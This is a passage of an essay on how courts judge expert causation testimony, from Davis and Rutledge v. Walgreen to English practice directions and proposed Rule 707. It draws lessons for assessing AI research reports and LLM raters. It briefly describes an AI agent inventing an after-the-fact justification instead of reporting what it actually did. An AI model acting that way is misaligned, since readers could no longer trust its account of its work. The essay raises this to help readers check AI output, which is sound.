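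An AI report repeats Kantor's mistake when it lists thirty sources and then concludes that "on balance, the evidence shows" something, without explaining how it weighed them. In the four-day-week example, the agent could have said how much weight it gave the factory study and why, so that the manufacturer could disagree with a particular step. With only the list and the conclusion, the manufacturer has to accept or reject the conclusion as a whole.

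### What the questioning revealed

Kantor had not explained his method, and worse problems came out when Lockheed's lawyers questioned him under oath. He had left out every study that found no link, including some with statistically significant results. He had cited one study as evidence on multiple sclerosis, but it was about something else. He had concluded that TCE increased the risk of Parkinson's disease, though a federal health agency had found that it did not. He also believed that a review written for a lawsuit, unlike one for a journal, didn't have to explain which studies it excluded, but the Supreme Court had ruled in *Kumho* that experts must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work.

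All his studies of multiple sclerosis had tested solvent mixtures that included chemicals other than the five at issue, and he couldn't rule those out as the cause. Green, Freedman and Gordis explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2011) that researchers who study an occupation often consider all its workers' exposures together, because separating one chemical from the rest may be impossible. Such results can be sound for the occupation but hard to use as evidence against a single chemical.

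The reader of an AI report can't question its author under oath. Asking the agent how it weighed the studies may help, but the agent may compose a new justification instead of describing what it did. The explanation is more useful if the agent includes it in the report, along with a record of its search and the studies it left out.

One of the trial judge's criticisms of Kantor was mistaken. He objected to associations that weren't statistically significant, and wrote that such a result essentially means the disease was equally common in exposed and unexposed people. A non-significant result means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference, and a small study will often miss a real effect. Judge Roth (2017), in *In re Zoloft*, refused to make statistical significance a fixed requirement, partly for this reason. Hill wondered in 1965 whether statisticians relied on significance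 tests too much. The Eleventh Circuit avoided the issue by assuming that Kantor had reliably found an association and asking how he got from there to a cause.

### Two experts who explained more

The expert in Lynch's case, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, gave the kind of explanation that Kantor didn't. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, blamed benzene for a leukemia that strikes fewer than four people in a million each year. Smith estimated that a conclusive study would need hundreds of thousands of heavily exposed workers. He therefore combined five kinds of evidence and explained what each contributed:

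- Benzene causes the broader family of leukemias to which Milward's belongs.
- All the leukemias in that family probably start in the same kind of stem cell.
- Benzene damages chromosomes in those cells.
- Benzene inhibits an enzyme, and some cancer drugs that inhibit the same enzyme cause this leukemia.
- The few studies of exposed workers had found more cases than expected.

Smith used the studies of workers only to answer one possible objection. He said that if no exposed worker had ever developed the disease, one might suppose that benzene didn't cause it.

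The trial judge excluded Smith's testimony because no single kind of evidence established the link. The appeals court reversed because the judge had required each part of the evidence to support the conclusion alone. Justice Stevens made the same criticism in *Joiner*. Smith could still have been wrong, and the defendants' experts disputed, for example, whether these leukemias share an origin. They could dispute that premise because he had stated it.

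Nicholas Jewell, the statistician in Roth's case, also explained more than Kantor, and his explanation helped get his testimony excluded. He concluded that the antidepressant Zoloft causes heart defects when women take it early in pregnancy. When a study found fewer defects among exposed babies, he stressed that the result wasn't significant, but he didn't do the same when a study found more. He described a formula for combining non-significant results but never used it. Three Danish studies had found an increase in defects, while a larger study that included nearly all their data found no significant increase. Jewell called the evidence consistent without explaining the difference. Roth wrote that an expert needs a stated method of weighting to keep such a review from becoming "a mere conclusion-oriented selection process".

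Courts sometimes judge an explanation partly by its length. The Eleventh Circuit noted that it had previously upheld the exclusion of an expert who gave most Bradford Hill factors only "a sentence or two". Length is a poor guide to an AI report, because a language model can write a page on every factor without weighing anything. A better test is whether the explanation would fit the opposite conclusion equally well. "We gave more weight to the stronger studies" fails this test because it would fit any conclusion. "We gave the factory study the most weight" passes, because that study found no change in productivity and so would not fit a conclusion that productivity changed.

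### Kendall's borrowed opinion

Kendall wrote that he had reviewed "the science" and other experts' reports, including Kantor's, and had concluded that the solvents could cause the diseases. Brasher treated this as another case of *ipse dixit*. Kendall had adopted Kantor's conclusion without examining how Kantor reached it, so his report omitted every step that Kantor's did.

A second expert who agrees with the first adds support only by checking the evidence, even though two experts look more convincing than one. The same problem can arise when one AI agent reads the studies and a second writes the report from its summary. If the summary leaves out the factory study, the second agent has no sign that it exists and may state the conclusion just as confidently. The second agent should open the main studies itself, or at least pass on the first agent's reasons and search record so that others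 can check them.

Kendall also argued that people living near the plant had a higher risk of disease, citing Charles Cowan's comparison of death rates in the zip code near the plant with death rates farther away. Cowan found significantly more deaths near the plant from Parkinson's disease and from "Diseases of Central Nervous System". The second category is much broader than multiple sclerosis, the disease most of the named plaintiffs had.

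On appeal, some of the plaintiffs called this a background risk assessment, which compares how often people develop a disease with and without the exposure. Cowan couldn't make that comparison with his figures. He had counted deaths instead of cases, and death rates also depend on how long patients survive and what doctors write on death certificates. Green and colleagues describe how doctors unfamiliar with mesothelioma, a rare cancer, recorded other causes of death, which delayed the discovery that asbestos causes it. Cowan also didn't know who had been exposed, so he would have had to assume that people near the plant were and people farther away weren't.

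The figures still have some value despite this second fault. Suppose the solvents double the risk of a disease, and that 30% of people near the plant and 10% of people farther away were exposed. The disease would be 1.3 times as common as normal near the plant and 1.1 times as common farther away, a ratio of only about 1.18. Sorting people by zip code would hide most of the effect. Green and colleagues say that dismissing an association because of random errors like these is generally misguided, since the errors usually make it look smaller than it is. The extra deaths near the plant needed an explanation, but the two areas could also differ in medical care or in the work people do, and Cowan had no exposure data to connect the deaths to the solvents. His figures were a good reason to measure exposure around the plant, but they didn't show that the solvents had caused the deaths.

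### How far the ruling goes

The Eleventh Circuit reviewed only whether the trial judge had acted within his discretion, and said it would defer to him unless his ruling was "manifestly erroneous". It didn't decide whether the solvents cause these diseases, or whether it would have excluded the experts itself. It upheld Kantor's exclusion because of the combined effect of his unexplained method and his thin Bradford Hill analysis, so it didn't settle whether either fault alone would have been enough. Experts also don't have to use the Bradford Hill factors at all.

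The court joined two other appeals courts in holding that a weight-of-the-evidence review is reliable only if the expert explains how he weighed the evidence. Trial judges in the court's three states now have to ask for that explanation, but they have wide latitude to decide how much detail is enough.

Judge Luck agreed with the result and wrote separately about dose, which the main opinion hardly discussed. He said plaintiffs in a case like this one must show what level of exposure harms people. Joiner's experts had left a similar gap when they relied on the mouse studies. The trial judge had expressly declined to hold the lack of a dose analysis against Kantor, so the judges who agreed to exclude him differed over what his report needed to contain. The Second Circuit has since shown that appeals judges can also be considerably more permissive.

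## Rutledge v. Walgreen and judges who disagree about the same reports

On July 13, 2026, two weeks before *Davis*, another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, restored three of five experts whom a trial judge had excluded. The case, *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), concerns acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol. Parents and children sued the manufacturer and several retailers for failing to warn that taking it during pregnancy could cause autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

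As in *Davis*, the plaintiffs first had to prove general causation. The trial judge, Denise Cote (2023), ruled in *In re: Acetaminophen* that none of their five experts had reached a reliable opinion, which ended about 550 cases. She and the three appeals judges agreed that all five experts were well qualified, and they read the same reports under the same rule. Their disagreements show which parts of a court test are hard to apply consistently.

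### What the studies had found

About 60% of pregnant women in the United States take acetaminophen. An unfounded warning against it can also lead to harm, because other common painkillers carry a risk of miscarriage or birth defects, and untreated fever or pain can be harmful.

Several large studies have found that ADHD is somewhat more common in children whose mothers took the drug, but there is less evidence on autism. Most of the risk ratios for ADHD lie between 1 and 2, where 1 means no difference and 2 means exposed children have the condition twice as often.

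Genes could explain some or all of the difference, a problem researchers call genetic confounding. They account for an estimated 74% of the variation in ADHD across the population, and about 80% of the variation in autism. Suppose a family predisposition triples a child's risk of ADHD, and 40% of mothers who took the drug have that predisposition, compared with 20% of other mothers. Even if the drug were harmless, exposed children would have ADHD about 1.29 times as often as the others (1.8 ÷ 1.4).

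The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the research repeatedly since 2014, and in 2023 it again found that the studies couldn't establish a cause. In 2021 a group of 13 authors, with 78 co-signers, urged doctors to caution pregnant women against indiscriminate use, but said they had avoided any claim about causation. Other scientists replied that the evidence was too weak even for a new warning.

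The plaintiffs' main expert, Andrea Baccarelli, went further than any of these groups and concluded that acetaminophen causes both conditions. Baccarelli is an epidemiologist who has since become dean of Harvard's school of public health. He found every Bradford Hill factor satisfied except specificity. Unlike Kantor in *Davis*, he said which factors he relied on most: consistency, strength and dose-response.

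### One analysis for two conditions

Baccarelli did a single Bradford Hill analysis of autism, ADHD and related symptoms. He reasoned that the conditions share symptoms and biological pathways, so a study of hyperactivity, for example, can be relevant to both.

Cote objected that doctors diagnose the two conditions by different criteria, and that the plaintiffs were suing over diagnoses, not symptoms. She also thought the combined analysis hid how little evidence there was on autism. Only two studies had compared autism diagnoses with use of the drug during pregnancy. Saunders (2019), with 141 autistic children and 199 others, found no link. Liew and colleagues (2016), with 64,322 Danish children, found a link only for autism combined with hyperkinetic disorder, a diagnosis similar to severe ADHD.

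The Second Circuit answered that epidemiologists often analyze several outcomes together. Researchers had done so for air pollution and various mental illnesses, and for e-cigarettes and several oral cancers. Johnson & Johnson's own scientists had grouped autism and ADHD with other developmental problems when they reviewed acetaminophen, and had counted one study's use of symptoms as a strength. A judge may not exclude an expert for doing what specialists routinely do outside court. The court added that Cote had separated the autism studies from the ADHD studies in her own opinion, so the combined analysis hadn't prevented her from telling them apart.

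The two courts disagreed about what one source contained. Alemany and colleagues (2021) pooled data from six European groups of children. The Second Circuit cited them as independent scientists who had examined the Bradford Hill factors for both conditions together. Cote had written that the article mentioned some of the factors briefly, by citing other research, and did no Bradford Hill analysis of its own. If her description is right, the article only weakly supports the appeals court's point, although the court had other examples.

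Those examples show that combining outcomes is an accepted choice, but not that evidence about ADHD is also evidence about autism, which a joint conclusion requires. Even Eric Hollander, the psychiatrist the plaintiffs called to defend the combined approach, said under questioning that he wasn't claiming a link with hyperactivity would prove that the drug causes both conditions.

Cote also noticed that Baccarelli's standard seemed to change with the result. Baccarelli had co-authored Laue and colleagues (2019), which found no harm, but he faulted it for measuring intelligence instead of autism or ADHD. He didn't raise that objection to another study by Liew's group, which found lower IQ scores in exposed children. The Second Circuit didn't discuss this comparison. The comparison is better evidence of a fault than the combined analysis itself, because an expert can defend including a broad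 range of outcomes, but not including an outcome only when the result favors his conclusion.

### What each factor requires

The appeals court also found that the trial judge had replaced epidemiologists' understanding of several Bradford Hill factors with her own.

| Factor | Trial judge's objection | Appeals court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dose-response | No study recorded the doses that women actually took | Researchers use the number of days as the best available substitute |
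| Biological plausibility | Nobody knows how autism or ADHD develops, so every proposed mechanism is a hypothesis | The factor requires a plausible mechanism, not a proven one |
| Strength | Most risk ratios were below 2, and experts in earlier cases had relied on ratios from 2.2 to 7.69 | No minimum exists, and epidemiologists accept some causes with small ratios, such as secondhand smoke for lung cancer |
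| Specificity | Its absence made the question complex and called for closer attention to confounding | Many epidemiologists give this factor little weight |

The appeals court has the better argument on plausibility. Hill himself wrote that nobody can demand it, because it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. If scientists already knew the mechanism, they would hardly need Hill's other factors.

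Strength is harder to judge, because a small risk ratio can reflect a real cause but can also easily result from confounding, as in the invented example of a family predisposition. Accepting Baccarelli's view of strength therefore depends on accepting his view of genetics.

He also relied on Baker and colleagues (2020), who measured acetaminophen in newborns' first stool instead of asking mothers what they remembered. They found a risk ratio of 2.43 for ADHD, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.41 to 4.21. Cote thought the wide interval undercut the result. It does leave the size of the association very uncertain, but the whole interval lies above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Her more serious objection was that the researchers hadn't controlled for genetics or for the illnesses that led women to take the drug. Baccarelli answered that confounding was less likely to explain such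 a large effect, and the Second Circuit noted that he had discussed genetics at length elsewhere in his report.

### Cherry-picking or a reasoned preference

The Second Circuit defined cherry-picking as citing the data that support a position while ignoring or discrediting the data that contradict it. An expert may prefer one study to another if he gives a coherent and scientifically plausible reason. The courts disagreed about whether Baccarelli had given such a reason for how he treated two studies of Norwegian siblings.

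A sibling comparison uses families in which the mother took the drug during one pregnancy but not another. If the drug causes ADHD, the exposed siblings should have it more often than the unexposed ones. If the family's genes or home explain the link, both groups should have about the same risk.

Brandlistuen and colleagues (2013) used questionnaires to compare three-year-old siblings and found more behavioral problems in those with long exposure. Gustavson and colleagues (2021) studied the same population when the children were old enough to have ADHD diagnoses. They first found about twice the risk with long exposure, a ratio of 2.02. When they compared siblings, the ratio fell to 1.06.

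Cote wrote that Baccarelli praised the earlier study, dismissed the later one and never explained why he treated them differently. The Second Circuit found an explanation in Baccarelli's report, where he argued that sibling comparisons tend to understate a drug's effect because they also cancel out some of the factors through which the drug may act. Gustavson's group acknowledged this limitation, and Baccarelli had concluded only that it was unclear whether much could be learned about genetics from either study.

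His reason can justify treating the two studies differently. If a method understates effects, a positive result is more convincing and a negative result less so. Gustavson's estimate was also imprecise. Its interval ran from 0.51 to 2.05, which is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the risk.

But Baccarelli also used a second method, the Navigation Guide, in which a reviewer rates the quality of each study. There he lowered the sibling result from "moderate" to "weak" evidence, partly because of this bias and partly because the study was small. He rated the earlier study "strong", although Cote pointed out that it shared the bias and had only 134 informative sibling pairs, compared with 380 families in the later one. The Second Circuit didn't consider this because it had already admitted his Bradford Hill analysis and saw no need to review the other method. An expert who objects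 to a study's size should apply the same objection to smaller studies that support his conclusion, or explain why size doesn't matter there.

The courts also disagreed about how Baccarelli treated the data on fathers. Ystrom and colleagues (2017) found a risk ratio for ADHD of 2.20 when mothers used the drug for at least 29 days, and 2.06 when fathers used it for as long before conception. A father's painkillers can't reach the fetus, so this result suggests that something in the family explains both figures. Baccarelli argued instead that the drug might affect sperm, a possibility the researchers had raised themselves, or that fathers' use might stand in for mothers' use, since couples often share a medicine cabinet. Cote called this treatment unsound, but the Second Circuit considered it a normal scientific argument and noted that fathers' and mothers' use was correlated.

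The medicine cabinet explanation is possible but not very good. An imperfect stand-in would usually show a clearly weaker association than the real exposure, but these two ratios are almost the same, though neither is precise. A reviewer could allow Baccarelli to make the argument and still reject it.

A later expert in the same litigation provides a much clearer case. After the first ruling, other plaintiffs hired the epidemiologist Roberta Ness, who wrote about ADHD alone and so avoided the objection to combining conditions. Cote's second ruling (2024) excluded her as well. Ness argued that the greatest danger came late in pregnancy. One of her sources, Liew and colleagues (2014), had reported risk ratios for each trimester in two ways:

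| Trimester of use | Diagnosis of hyperkinetic disorder | Use of ADHD medication |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.35 (significant) | 1.09 |
| Second | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Third | 1.22 | 1.28 (significant) |

The diagnoses suggest that the risk falls as pregnancy goes on, and the medication figures suggest that it rises. Ness used only the third-trimester figure for medication. She also quoted the FDA as finding a "consistent association" with ADHD but left out the next sentence, where the FDA said that the results for particular trimesters were not consistent. Her figure and quotation were both accurate, so someone checking each citation would probably pass them. To see the problem, a checker would have to read the rest of the table and the FDA's next sentence.

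Ness had also written that she would worry more about genetics if someone repeated the Norwegian sibling result. Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) repeated it in Sweden, in a study published the day Ness testified. They found a ratio of 1.07 in the whole population and 0.98 among siblings, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.02 for the siblings. Ness objected that just 7.49% of the mothers reported using acetaminophen, far below the usual estimates. The researchers had considered that problem and judged that it couldn't explain their result. The interval is narrow enough to overcome the objection that the Norwegian study was too small, but the objection that sibling comparisons understate effects remains.

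The Second Circuit set aside the judgment in Ness's case so that the trial court could reconsider her exclusion, but it didn't rule on her reliability.

### Relying on disputed studies

Cote applied a rule that experts must not go beyond the limits that researchers place on their own studies. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Joiner* about a study of Italian capacitor workers. The Second Circuit accepted the concern but found that she had applied the rule too strictly to a method that combines many imperfect studies. A study that can't prove causation by itself may still support one Bradford Hill factor, especially if other studies make up for its weaknesses.

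The hardest example was Ji and colleagues (2020), who measured acetaminophen in umbilical cord blood. Children in the third with the highest levels were 3.65 times as likely to have an autism diagnosis as those in the lowest third. But acetaminophen has a half-life of less than three hours, so cord blood shows only what the mother took around the time of birth. The researchers also found the drug in every sample, although only about half of pregnant women take it.

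Cote called the study "largely irrelevant". Baccarelli had admitted both problems and answered them. He said women with only a trace of the drug, perhaps from drinking water, would all fall into the lowest third, so false positives shouldn't create a difference between the groups. He also said that because the test missed earlier use, it might understate the effect of taking the drug throughout pregnancy. The Second Circuit ruled that these answers were enough for a jury to hear, and that the study's defects affected only its weight.

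The answer about false positives is reasonable. The answer about earlier use assumes that women with high levels at birth had also taken more of the drug earlier. If they hadn't, the study measures the effect of painkillers during labor, or of whatever made the labor painful. The appeals court didn't ask for evidence of this assumption.

The autism studies also disagreed with each other. Liew's group found a link for autism with hyperkinetic disorder but not without it. Ji's group found the reverse, a link for autism without ADHD but not for the two together. Cote thought that an expert who called the evidence consistent had to explain this. The Second Circuit defended Baccarelli's use of each study separately and noted that the researchers had described their results as agreeing with earlier work, but it didn't explain how the two patterns fit together.

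Cote had also criticized Baccarelli for citing two pooled analyses in support of consistency but omitting the most recent one, by Ricci and colleagues (2023), which he had praised elsewhere in his report. Ricci's group had found the autism studies too few and too different to pool. The appeals court cited the same analysis in his favor on dose-response without mentioning that he had left it out of his discussion of consistency.

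### The other four experts

Hollander's task was to explain how autism and ADHD overlap. He cited, for example, brain scans in which differences between children matched their behavior better than their diagnoses. Cote found his account of the overlap reliable but largely irrelevant, because Hollander never said how to carry out a combined causal analysis. The Second Circuit restored this part of his testimony as useful background. The plaintiffs didn't appeal the exclusion of Hollander's own Bradford Hill analysis, which Cote said largely copied Baccarelli's.

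Brandon Pearson, a toxicologist, reviewed experiments on animals and cells. Some rodents became more active after exposure and others less. Pearson argued that a change in either direction shows the drug disrupts development. Cote considered that argument a bare assertion, but the Second Circuit pointed to published guidance that treats variability as a possible sign of an effect. It was also impressed by how he handled contrary results. Five of eight laboratory studies found toxicity to nerve cells, and he explained why each of the other three didn't. In one, for instance, the researchers had used acetaminophen as a supposedly harmless comparison, at a dose too small to do damage.

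Counting changes in both directions makes it easier to mistake chance for a drug effect, a problem the appeals court didn't consider. Suppose researchers test 20 unrelated behaviors and the drug does nothing. At the usual 5% cutoff, the chance of at least one significant change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Cote criticized another expert, Robert Cabrera, over repeated testing, and the same criticism applies to Pearson unless the studies he used corrected for it.

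Cabrera, who studies birth defects, stayed excluded. He found all but one of the Bradford Hill factors satisfied, but didn't say how much each counted or how they worked together. The Second Circuit's reasoning, which agrees with *Davis*, was that a juror who rejected his view of one factor would have no way to tell whether his conclusion still held.

Cabrera's treatment of animal studies was worse, though the appeals court didn't review it. His theory required acetaminophen to reduce glutathione, a protective substance, in the fetal brain. Cote counted sixteen relevant measurements in a rat study that Cabrera cited. One supported his theory, and he presented it without mentioning the other fifteen. Pearson, by contrast, discussed the results that went against him.

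Stan Louie, a professor of clinical pharmacy, stayed excluded because of an analytical gap. He claimed that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days during pregnancy doubles the risk of autism and ADHD. None of the three studies he cited for this looked at autism diagnoses, and one didn't look at ADHD diagnoses either. The studies also compared women who took no acetaminophen with all women who took it for roughly four weeks or more, up to the full 280 days of pregnancy.

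An average for that group doesn't show where the danger begins. If half the women took the drug for 30 days and had no extra risk, and the other half took it for 200 days and had triple the risk, the average would be double. Louie needed evidence that the risk had already doubled at 28 days, but 28 days was only where the researchers had divided their groups.

### Reliable but unpersuasive

Under the Second Circuit's ruling, a judge decides whether an expert has used an accepted method, dealt with the contrary evidence and given reasons within normal scientific debate. If so, the jury decides whether those reasons are convincing. The court said several times that Baccarelli might fail to convince a jury, perhaps for the reasons Cote gave.

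Even when other scientists agree, the court expects a judge to take a "hard look" at the literature and find out whether it reflects how specialists work or only an isolated view that the field has rejected or would reject.

Critics can argue that this approach neglects the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, which took effect 17 days before Cote ruled and was meant to stop judges from leaving weak data and badly applied methods to juries. The Second Circuit left the jury several such problems, including the missing mechanism and the defects of the cord-blood study. A trial judge who reads the opinion may conclude that almost any defect can be left to the jury as long as the expert has mentioned it.

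Another objection is that the Second Circuit, in several places, tested a weaker claim than the one Baccarelli made. He wrote that there *is* a causal relationship, but the court asked only whether his evidence could support "plausible" causality. Evidence that makes a causal relationship plausible may fall well short of showing that it exists. The amended rule applies to the opinion itself, so the court should have tested the claim as he wrote it.

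The court defended its approach in a footnote. It accepted that judges must look hard at how experts apply their methods, but said that this doesn't allow them to exclude an opinion because they find it unpersuasive. It told judges to aim for a middle ground and admitted that this is "easier said than done". The committee supports part of this defense in its notes, where it accepts that experts who reach opposite conclusions may both qualify.

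This defense works well for the sibling studies, where the appeals court read Baccarelli's reason and found it scientifically respectable, but less well where the court skipped a criticism, such as the one about his uneven treatment of small studies. Cote had also charged more broadly that all of Baccarelli's departures from good practice favored the same side. If a fair reviewer were equally likely to settle each of eight close questions either way, all eight would favor the plaintiffs only once in 256 times. Real choices aren't independent coin tosses, and the evidence may favor one side, but a pattern like that needs an explanation even when each choice looks defensible. Justice Stevens complained in *Joiner* that the courts had judged the studies one at a time, and the appeals court in *Rutledge* did much the same with Baccarelli's choices.

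The ruling left the outcome of the lawsuits open. The Second Circuit hadn't reviewed the companies' experts, and it judged the reports on the record as it stood in 2023. It suggested that the trial court might ask both sides about the many studies published since then.

### How consistently judges apply the tests

Research on judges also gives reason to expect disagreement. In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about the *Daubert* factors. Most showed a clear understanding of peer review and general acceptance. Only about one in twenty could explain falsifiability, the idea that a test could prove a theory wrong, and about as few could explain error rates. The great majority still supported the gatekeeping role *Daubert* gave them.

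Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested judges' decisions instead of their definitions. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that an expert wanted to use in court. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one with no control group, a confounding factor, or an experimenter whose expectations could affect the results. The flaws did not clearly affect whether the judges would admit the evidence.

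Both studies are more than twenty years old, and neither gave judges the help they get in a large lawsuit. Cote had reports from eleven experts and detailed briefs from both sides, and her opinion is almost 150 pages long. She plainly understood confounding and confidence intervals, so better training would not have resolved most of her disagreements with the appeals court.

The two courts reached the same result for two of the five experts. Even that overstates how much they agreed, because an appeals court defers to the trial judge and may uphold a ruling it wouldn't have made. The Second Circuit acknowledged some evidence that scientists don't always think they need to weigh the factors explicitly, but it upheld Cabrera's exclusion because earlier decisions supported the trial judge.

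Raters who apply a court test as a rubric will probably split in similar ways, whether they are people or LLM judges. Some of these splits are avoidable. Cote said that Baccarelli had given no reason for treating the sibling studies differently, but the Second Circuit found one in his report. Raters can settle that kind of question if the rubric requires them to quote the author's reason or record that they found none. They can then score separately whether the reason is good.

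Rejecting a whole report for a single error creates more disagreement. Cote relied on earlier decisions holding that one unreliable step makes the whole opinion inadmissible. Suppose a report has ten sound steps, and a careful rater correctly passes each of them 95% of the time. The rater will pass the whole report only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Two such raters, making their mistakes independently, will give the same verdict on the report only about 52% of the time, barely more often than by chance. If they scored each step separately, they would agree on about 90% of the steps.

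Raters may also agree about which reports have the largest gaps but disagree about how large a gap is acceptable. The rulings fit that explanation, since both courts excluded Cabrera and Louie and only the trial judge excluded the rest. But they can't confirm it, because excluding all five experts doesn't show which ones the trial judge thought came closest to passing. A graded score for each expert would show this.

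## An English checklist and a proposed US rule for machine evidence

The judges in *Davis* and *Rutledge* applied one short rule and a long line of earlier decisions. Criminal courts in England and Wales have something closer to a checklist of the main faults that can make an expert's opinion unreliable. A checklist gives different readers the same faults to look for, but they can still disagree about how large a gap between evidence and conclusion is acceptable.

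### The Law Commission's proposal

English judges often admitted doubtful expert evidence and left juries to decide how much weight it deserved. The Open University cites *R v Dallagher* as an example of the harm this can do. Prosecutors had relied partly on ear prints to convict a man. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. Prosecutors dropped the case after DNA evidence cleared him.

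According to the UK Government's *The Government's response to the Law Commission report* (2013), a 2005 House of Commons committee inquiry into forensic science prompted the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, to publish proposals in March 2011. The Law Commission wanted judges to admit an expert's opinion only if it was sufficiently reliable, and to have guidance on the main reasons an opinion might not be. Its draft bill required an opinion to be soundly based and no stronger than its grounds warranted. The second condition directly banned overclaiming. American rulemakers later considered a similar ban for Rule 702 but settled for milder wording.

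*Expert Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* explains that the government declined to enact the bill because it wasn't certain that savings would cover the extra costs. The government instead asked the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to make sure courts got more information about an expert's reliability. Judges still got most of the Commission's test without an act of Parliament. The Commission's list then went into the Criminal Practice Directions, the senior judiciary's instructions to the criminal courts. *‘A new and more rigorous approach’ to expert evidence in England* notes that the Court of Appeal had by then held, in *R v Dlugosz* and other cases, that expert evidence must be sufficiently reliable.

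The current directions took effect on 29 May 2023. Chapter 7, which covers experts, replaces three parts of the 2015 version, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Summary of New Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2023). The new version explicitly requires an opinion to be "sufficiently reliable to be admitted". Morgan, in *Criminal Procedure Rules*, quotes Professor Keith Rix's advice that experts should therefore include a methodology section detailed enough for the court to assess their reliability. Kantor's report in *Davis* would also have failed on that point in England.

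Under the directions, judges can consider factors including the quality of the expert's data, whether the expert explains how safe an inference is, and whether the methods followed established practice. If the methods didn't, judges can consider whether the expert properly explained why. Experts must also disclose anything that might undermine their opinion. Guidance from the CPS, the public prosecution service, gives examples such as a fee that depends on the outcome of the case, or a judge's criticism of the expert. Readers of an AI report could use similar information, such as whether the company behind the agent sells a product the report recommends.

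### Five flaws, and what a reader can check

The directions also list five flaws that judges should look out for in an expert's opinion. The table applies them to the invented report on the four-day week and shows how much a reader could check without opening the report's sources.

| Flaw | Example from the four-day-week report | What the reader can check from the report alone |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis that nobody has tested enough, or that has failed a test | A shorter week raises productivity in any industry | Whether the author cites a test, but not whether other tests exist |
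| An unjustifiable assumption | Factories respond to a shorter week as software firms do | Whether the argument needs the assumption, and whether the author defends it |
| Flawed data | The software firms may have miscounted their output | Warning signs only, such as firms counting their own output |
| A method that is badly carried out or unsuitable for the case | A trial that measured sick leave serves as evidence on productivity | Whether the method suits the question, but not how well the researchers carried it out |
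| An inference or conclusion not properly reached | Output rose 8% in software firms, so productivity will rise 8% in factories | Most of the flaw, provided the report describes its studies accurately |

Ear-print matching is an example of relying on an untested hypothesis. An examiner who matches a print to a suspect assumes that different people's ear prints can be told apart. A reader of the examiner's report can see whether it cites a test of that assumption, but would have to search the literature to find out whether anyone had run one. A hypothesis that has failed a test is easier to spot when the author cites the test. For example, the factory study found no change in productivity, which already counts against the hypothesis that a shorter week helps everywhere.

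An assumption is harder to find if the author never states it, as with the missing premises in the four-day-week report. Even when readers find one, they can usually show from the report alone only that the author hasn't justified it. The directions refer to an *unjustifiable* assumption, which is a stronger charge because it means nobody could justify it, and readers may need to know the subject to tell the difference. A factory manager, for example, might know from experience that the assumption about software firms holds for one plant.

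You can rarely tell from a report that its data are flawed, although simple arithmetic sometimes reveals an error. If the report claimed that 34% of the 40 software firms had raised their output, the figure would have to be wrong, because 13 firms are 32.5% and 14 are 35%. But if each firm had counted canceled orders as output, the average could still look normal.

The fourth flaw combines two questions. Readers can tell from the report that the nurse trial measured the wrong outcome. To judge whether the researchers recorded sick leave properly, they need the original study, because a one-sentence summary won't include that detail.

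The last flaw is an inferential gap between a finding and the conclusion drawn from it, which English courts have met in DNA cases. A scientist may correctly identify whose DNA is on a knife and then infer that this person handled the knife during an attack. That inference needs separate support, because the DNA could have reached the knife in other ways. The reader can often see this kind of gap because the finding and the conclusion are both on the page.

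Naming the flaw doesn't help much in deciding a close case, however, because the directions don't define "properly". The flaws also overlap. One reader might call the step from software firms to factories an unjustifiable assumption, and another might call it an inference not properly reached. A scorer who counted only matching labels would record a disagreement, even though both readers had found the same fault.

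Nobody seems to have published a count of how often English judges use the list. Ward (2020), in *Explaining and trusting expert evidence*, found a "dearth of case-law" on how reliable an opinion has to be. He proposed borrowing a standard from the law on second-hand statements, under which evidence must be "potentially safely reliable". The shortage of rulings could mean that judges seldom apply the list, that lawyers seldom object to experts, or that prosecutors drop weak experts before trial. In the Open University's view, the directions effectively require judges to assess reliability. Practice can differ from that duty, as with the Florida judges who were about as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one.

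### Machine output without an expert

The English list is written for human experts. American rulemakers have spent three years on evidence that comes from a machine.

Rule 702 already requires a human expert who relies on AI to show that the opinion is reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply when nobody with expertise testifies. For example, a police officer might run a face-recognition program without knowing how it works and tell the jury that it matched the defendant. The officer may not have to satisfy Rule 702, although an analyst who had compared the faces by eye would. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no evidence rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

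Proposed Rule 707 would close this loophole. The version published in 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)" (quoted in Zierman, 2026, *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*). The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. Under the draft, if Joiner's lawyers had offered an AI report on PCBs instead of testimony from two doctors, the report would have had to meet the same test as the testimony.

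### From public comment to a new draft

Federal rulemakers began studying AI in October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which also wrote the notes to Rule 702, recommended publishing Rule 707 for comment. The vote was eight to one, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The Standing Committee, which supervises the evidence committee, agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that only the Justice Department voted no. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the evidence committee, said at the time that the committee didn't know whether the rule should ultimately be approved.

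The public could comment from August 2025 until February 16, 2026. There were two hearings, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments before its May meeting. Of the 59 that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

On May 7 the committee chose not to advance the published text. It considered three ways of rewriting it, which differed mainly in when a party would need an expert:

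- an expert must show the judge that the AI is reliable;
- an expert must ordinarily do so, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests;
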